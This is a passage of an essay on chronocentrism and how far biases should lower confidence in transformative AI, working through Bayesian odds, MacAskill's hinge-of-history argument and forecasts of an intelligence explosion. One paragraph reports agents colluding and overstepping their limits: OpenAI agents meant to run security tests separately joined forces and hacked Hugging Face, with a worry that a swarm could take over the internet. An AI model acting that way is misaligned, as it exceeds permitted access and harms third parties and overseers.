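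His definition can mislead when the thing believed is rare, because a belief that is probably false can still be evidence for the claim. He calls a process "anti-reliable" if it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and says we can infer that such a belief is false. In the top row of the table, 84 percent of people's beliefs that their era is special are false, so the process is anti-reliable by his definition. Any one of those beliefs is probably false, but the fact that someone holds it still makes the claim about 16 times as probable as it was before.

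### Counting the bias twice

A starting probability can come from counting eras or from counting claims. In the example with *b* at 0.5, a historian who counts eras finds that 1 percent were special. One who counts the times people called their era special finds that they were right 1.9 percent of the time. The second figure already includes the effect of the bias, because false alarms make it so low. If the historian then lowers it further because people exaggerate, she counts the bias twice.

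It is easy to count a bias twice, because people rarely say where their starting probability came from. Suppose a man says that prophets have been announcing the end of the world for two thousand years, so he gives the latest prediction a 1 percent chance. He adds that people believe such things because they want their lives to have meaning. That desire may explain why the earlier predictions failed, but he has already taken the failures into account, so it gives him no reason to go below 1 percent.

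Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake. They might start from the 1.9 percent success rate of past claims, then multiply the odds by 1.9 because people believe the latest one, and get 3.5 percent. This counts belief twice, because the success rate already comes from claims that people believed.

Lowering the probability further is reasonable if the people making today's claim are more biased than those who made the earlier ones, perhaps because they have more money at stake. It is also reasonable to combine a low starting probability with an appeal to bias if the starting probability does not come from a record of failed claims. MacAskill combines the two in arguing against the hinge of history hypothesis.

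### Treating people with the same bias as independent witnesses

Lewis recalls that people used to think a thing was probably true if it seemed obviously true to a hundred men. This is a good rule if the hundred make their mistakes independently. With *b* at 0.5, one person's belief multiplies the odds by only 1.9, but the agreement of ten independent people would multiply them by:

1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613.

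That would raise the probability from 1 to 86 percent. But contemporaries often share their mistakes, as the AI forecasters did. Suppose the ten people always agree with each other, and all believe their era is special in half of ordinary eras and 95 percent of special ones. Hearing from all ten is then no better than hearing from one, and the probability is still 1.9 percent.

Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small chance of a shared mistake limits how strong the evidence from agreement can be. If there is a 10 percent chance that everyone in an ordinary era would call it special, unanimous agreement can multiply the odds that an era is special by at most 10, however many people agree. A probability of 1 percent would rise to no more than about 9 percent.

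The 39 percent of Americans who told Pew that these are the end times represent roughly 100 million adults, but they provide far fewer than 100 million independent pieces of evidence. Agreement among a hundred sceptics is no better evidence if they all assume that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty.

### Correcting for only one bias

Lewis called Bulverism "a truly democratic game" because anyone can play it. A sceptic can say that enthusiasts want to live at a turning point, and an enthusiast can reply that sceptics do not want to rethink their pensions. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often attributing bias to people who disagree can help someone rationally keep a belief. It is much less likely to help someone who is biased in the other direction.

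When someone calls their era ordinary, the odds that it is special are multiplied by (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*), where *a* is the chance that a person calls a special era special and *b* is the chance that they call an ordinary era special. If people often overrate their era but rarely underrate it, with *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.5, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. A sceptic's opinion is then strong evidence that the era is ordinary, because people rarely overlook a special one.

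Now suppose people also have a normalcy bias. Of those who would otherwise call their era special, 60 percent call it ordinary, whether it is special or not. This lowers *a* to 0.38 and *b* to 0.2.

| Number by which the odds are multiplied | People only overrate their era | People also have a normalcy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Someone calls the era special | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Someone calls the era ordinary | 0.1 | 0.78 |

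The enthusiast's opinion is exactly as strong as evidence as it was before, because the second bias reduced *a* and *b* in the same proportion. But the sceptic's opinion is now very weak evidence. Anyone who corrected only for the tendency to overrate the present would cut the odds by 90 percent after hearing from a sceptic, when they should cut them by about 22 percent.

The second bias may not affect both kinds of era equally. If special eras arise mostly from the gradual or compounding changes that people tend to miss, *a* will fall by a larger proportion than *b*. The enthusiast's opinion then becomes weaker evidence too, which makes evidence that does not depend on what people think of their own time even more important.

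## How far should these biases lower confidence in transformative AI?

How far these biases should lower confidence depends on the claim being made. In September 2026, AI developers and researchers made two claims about the present that a sceptic might attribute to chronocentrism, though neither was that this is the most important time in history.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that since roughly the summer "AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. He gives no figure for the acceleration in that passage. He was also alarmed when OpenAI agents, which should have been completing security tests separately, joined forces and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He concludes that "we must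 slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the possibility that AI will speed up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They are more cautious about whether an explosion would follow, writing that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible and that it "could be the most consequential technological development in history".

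Measurements can test Amodei's claim about the summer because it is about something that has already happened. Chan and colleagues' central claim is harder to test because an explosion could be possible and still never happen.

### MacAskill's case against the hinge of history

MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) examines a much stronger claim, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort now instead of investing it for later. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought humanity would pass through its most dangerous period in the next few centuries.

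MacAskill starts by treating himself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. If there will be a hundred trillion people, his chance of being among the million most influential is:

1 million ÷ 100 trillion = 1 in 100 million.

To raise that probability to 1 in 10, MacAskill would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. By his estimate, a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3. The case for a uniquely influential present consists of informal arguments, such as the claim that whoever controls superhuman AI could fix humanity's values forever. MacAskill does not see how such arguments could deserve millions of times more weight than a good experiment.

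He also calls the conclusion "fishy", and compares it to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Every order is equally unlikely from a shuffled pack, but perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled. Similarly, people who conclude that they are among the most influential ever should suspect their own reasoning, because biased reasoning could easily lead to that conclusion. The biases he has in mind include salience, since present events are easier to notice than past or future ones, and confirmation bias, since people who want more action against extinction, himself included, have a reason to overstate the danger.

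His example of salience is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The example is awkward because Qin did unify China in 221 BC, with consequences that lasted for centuries. Li Si was exaggerating, but anyone who ignored him for exaggerating would have missed something important.

MacAskill's argument depends less on the bias than on the starting probability. Suppose that, out of a hundred trillion people, the million most influential all recognize their position, and one in 1,000 of the rest wrongly claim to be among them. There will be about 100 billion mistaken claims and a million correct ones, so a claim has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. If people were ten times less prone to this mistake, the chance would still be only about 1 in 10,000.

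### How low should the starting probability be?

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will follow us, so if we knew it was true, we would also know that humanity was not about to die out. But Parfit thought the present was critical largely because humanity might die out.

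Mogensen shows that allowing for this possibility changes the arithmetic. If the size of the future population is uncertain, we cannot just divide by its average. We have to work out the chance of being among the most influential for each possible size, then average those chances. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. In that case the million most influential people still to live would all be among them, and each person's chance of being one would be 1 in 7,700. That possibility alone contributes:

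0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000.

Raising 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 8,600, which requires strong evidence but is far below 10 million. Mogensen's mathematics is right, but a 10 percent chance that this generation is the last is already a striking belief about the present, and a sceptic can reject it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 instead, its contribution to the starting probability falls to 1 in 77 million, close to MacAskill's 1 in 100 million. The two philosophers therefore disagree partly about how dangerous the present is, which no rule for choosing a starting probability can settle.

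Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied to MacAskill under the 2019 blog post that grew into the chapter, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He proposed a starting probability that favours earlier people. There is a good reason to do this for events that can happen only once, such as extinction or a permanent takeover, because an early occurrence rules out a later one. The statistical rule Ord suggested, known as a Jeffreys prior, can be applied to such an event. After *n* centuries without it, the chance that it happens in the next century is:

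1 ÷ (2*n* + 2).

Counting the roughly 100 centuries since farming began gives about 0.5 percent, while counting the 2,000 or so since our species appeared gives 0.025 percent. MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on which cases we include. He also objects that Ord treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful", but it is different, because extinction prevents anyone from being influential later, whereas a very funny person doesn't prevent anyone from being funnier later.

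MacAskill accepts that early people may have more influence, but he wants to count this as evidence instead of building it into the starting probability. Either method is fine if we count it only once.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, agrees that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but denies that transformative AI within a few decades is as extraordinary as it sounds. MacAskill's own chapter contains one of the best arguments for this. If the world economy grew by just 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down eventually, which makes the present period of fast growth very unusual. MacAskill says that anyone who sees a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in such a period should see at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within these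 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, 10 percent comes to 1 in 1,000 for each century.

Transformative AI has a much higher starting probability than the hinge of history because it need not be more important than every other event, past or future. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are two transformations of the required size in roughly 100 centuries, or about 2 percent per century. Raising that to 50 percent takes a likelihood ratio of only 49. Two cases are too few for a reliable base rate, and the next transformation might not come from AI. But even if the starting probability were ten times lower, ordinary evidence could still be enough to support the claim.

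MacAskill also argues, without appealing to bias, that people can do more good today than in 1600 because they know more about science and ethics, so later generations will probably be able to do more still. Mogensen replies that this reasoning makes the present the most influential time so far, which should be very unlikely by MacAskill's own method.

### What AI can measurably do

To conclude that AI is historic, people have to assess what it can do now, project its future capabilities, judge how those will affect research and the economy, and decide whether the effects will last. Each step is subject to different biases.

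Chronocentrism has the least influence on measurements of AI capability, because whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on what the examiner believes about their era. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could do only seconds-long AI research tasks, and that they now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. They also report failures, including research debugging problems at OpenAI that GPT-6 could not solve but experienced people could.

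Some of the figures involve more judgement. Anthropic says the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026, but it used its own models to rate the work. People also choose which tests to publicize, so a list of impressive scores can exaggerate progress even if each score is correct.

Measurements are also becoming less reliable for the most capable models, where they matter most. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Above that level, people have to rely more on their impressions of a model's capability, which makes bias a bigger problem.

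Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, does not show the drastic acceleration Amodei describes. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. But METR's November investigation found an acceleration at Anthropic, and Amodei may have had unreleased models in mind. The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole.

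### Where the trend leads

Extrapolation depends more on judgement, because somebody has to choose the trend. Chan and colleagues note that METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. They write that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long AI research projects at around mid-2028. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the choice of doubling time has a huge effect:

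| Doubling time | Length of task by mid-2028, in working time |
|---|---|
| 7 months | about 6 weeks |
| 4 months | about 10 months |
| 3 months | about 4 years |

Without misreading any data, someone who feels that the times are extraordinary may pick the three-month trend, while someone who feels that they are ordinary may pick the seven-month one. Exponential growth bias has the opposite effect to chronocentrism, because even people who accept a doubling time tend to underestimate the growth it implies. This bias affects guesses more than calculations, so forecasters can avoid it by using the formula.

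Everyone has to judge whether the trend will continue, and past forecasts are only a limited guide. Recent forecasts of AI test scores were mostly about right or too low, but forecasts of practical benefits were often too high.

### What it does to research and the economy

The case for an intelligence explosion depends on a number that Chan and colleagues call *r*, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers. Each improvement then speeds up the next if *r* is above 1, but progress slows if *r* is below 1 because good ideas become harder to find.

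The estimates they use come from three subfields of AI and average out to an *r* of about 1.4. At that value, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. But the 90 percent intervals for two of the three subfields include values of *r* well below 1. If *r* were 0.8 and ideas still got harder to find at the same rate, each doubling would take about 15 percent longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than six years.

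Chan and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain their estimates of *r* are. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better hardware, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. These problems have little to do with how people feel about their own era.

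Tasks that AI cannot do could also hold up progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can perform from the amount of research it produces with a given amount of computing power. If AI makes 80 percent of a project 100 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project is only 4.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up 95 percent by the same factor, the project is about 17 times as fast. The same paper notes that there is still no agreed way to measure how far AI has automated research, so estimates can depend heavily on impressions.

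*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more computing power or human researchers. Chan and colleagues cite it for the view that productivity gains have not reached that threshold but are probably approaching it. Naam's finding that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks makes it less certain how close the threshold is.

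Effects on the wider economy are even harder to judge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because companies and institutions change slowly. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In a later joint article with the AI 2027 team, they agreed that AI would stop being normal if there were soon systems in use that could do nearly everything people can do. The two groups therefore disagree largely about what AI will be able to do and when.

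People can overestimate or underestimate new technology. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But gradual changes are easy to overlook, as Americans overlooked the computer in 1986, and a manager who has seen several oversold technologies may dismiss one that works.

### Whether it will matter in a thousand years

People judge lasting importance almost entirely by impression, since no test measures it and most of the consequences lie in the future. Salience and the wish to live at a turning point could easily inflate these judgements, while normalcy bias and reluctance to accept new duties could lower them.

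People also tend to assume that if AI is transformative, this must be the most important century. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of transforming society this century, but four equally large transformations will follow. If each of the five is equally likely to matter most, the chance that this century is the most important is 10 percent. Anyone who thinks it is much higher needs a reason to expect AI to have effects that are harder to reverse or replace, such as extinction or a permanent takeover. Evidence that AI is improving quickly would not be enough.

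### Insiders who call for a slowdown

Company leaders have an obvious interest in calling their technology powerful, but calling for limits on it seems to go against that interest. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes readings of Amodei's essay that range from marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale to a proposal that does not go nearly far enough. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration to American regulators, the first formal step towards such a sale.

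A warning is better evidence of sincerity if the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. Anthropic would lose much less from a slowdown that applied to every company than from slowing down alone. Amodei writes that coordination could give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Letting outside evaluators work inside the company is riskier for Anthropic, because they might report something embarrassing.

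Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If it takes six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, the delays will add up to 84 days, and the company can keep using its older models in the meantime. Amodei calls the waiting period a small first step, and it is weak evidence that he is willing to sacrifice much.

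Suppose 40 percent of company heads who believe that AI is accelerating would publish such a call, and 20 percent of those who do not believe it would. The call then doubles the odds that Amodei believes what he wrote. It raises the odds that the claim is true by less, because he could be sincere and wrong. METR's findings at Anthropic are more useful because they concern the acceleration itself.

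Only four of the 22 people who signed the paper by Chan and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation, so a financial motive is a poor explanation for the paper as a whole. Some of the others have warned about AI for years and may be reluctant to change their minds, but some well-known sceptics have also held their views for years and may be reluctant too.

### Three sizes of discount

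To compare discounts, suppose transformative AI this century starts at 2 percent, as the count of past revolutions suggests. Measurements have a likelihood ratio of 20, and people's impressions, taken at face value, have a ratio of 5. If they are independent, the odds become:

1 to 49 × 20 × 5 = 100 to 49, or 67 percent.

These ratios are assumptions, and different ones would change every figure in the table, but they make it possible to compare the effect of each discount.

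| Discount for bias | Ratio for measurements | Ratio for impressions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 67% |
| Negligible | 20 | 4 | 62% |
| Moderate | 15 | 2 | 38% |
| Large | 2 | 1 | 4% |

It is reasonable to lower confidence very little if forecasts rest mainly on measurements, or if the tendencies to overrate and underrate the present roughly cancel out. People who have built an explicit model and published its inputs can make a good case that their forecasts rest mainly on measurements. Nobody has shown that the two tendencies cancel out, because no study has measured both in the same people judging the same technology.

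A moderate discount gives impressions some weight, but much less than they seem to deserve, because contemporaries share sources and mistakes. It also gives measurements somewhat less weight, because people who already believe that AI is historic choose many of the tests and trends. This seems the easiest of the three to defend. The discount should be larger for a claim about productivity than for a test score, and larger still for a claim about the next thousand years.

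A large discount needs a much stronger assumption. Even if we ignored impressions completely, the measurements would still give 29 percent. To get down to 4 percent, we would have to believe that the measured progress would look nearly the same if AI were never going to transform society. That could be true. Benchmarks might be poor measures of useful work, or *r* might be well below 1. But these are claims about AI, so sceptics need to support them with evidence about AI, not with research showing that people overrate their own era.

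A large discount may still be right for the claim that we live at the hinge of history. Starting from a probability of 1 in 100 million, a combined likelihood ratio of 100 gives 1 in a million, and discarding every impression would lower the result to 1 in 5 million. Someone who starts from 1 in 1,000 would reach about 9 percent with the same evidence, or 2 percent without the impressions. The starting probability affects the result far more than the discount for bias does.

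Even a low probability can justify paying attention. Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) quotes Karnofsky comparing the situation to early January 2020, when people knew too little about COVID to be sure but enough to be "highly alert". COVID is a favorable example because that alarm turned out to be real, and the Ebola forecasts of 2014 would have supported his case less well. Still, he is right that if we wait for certainty, it could be too late to act.
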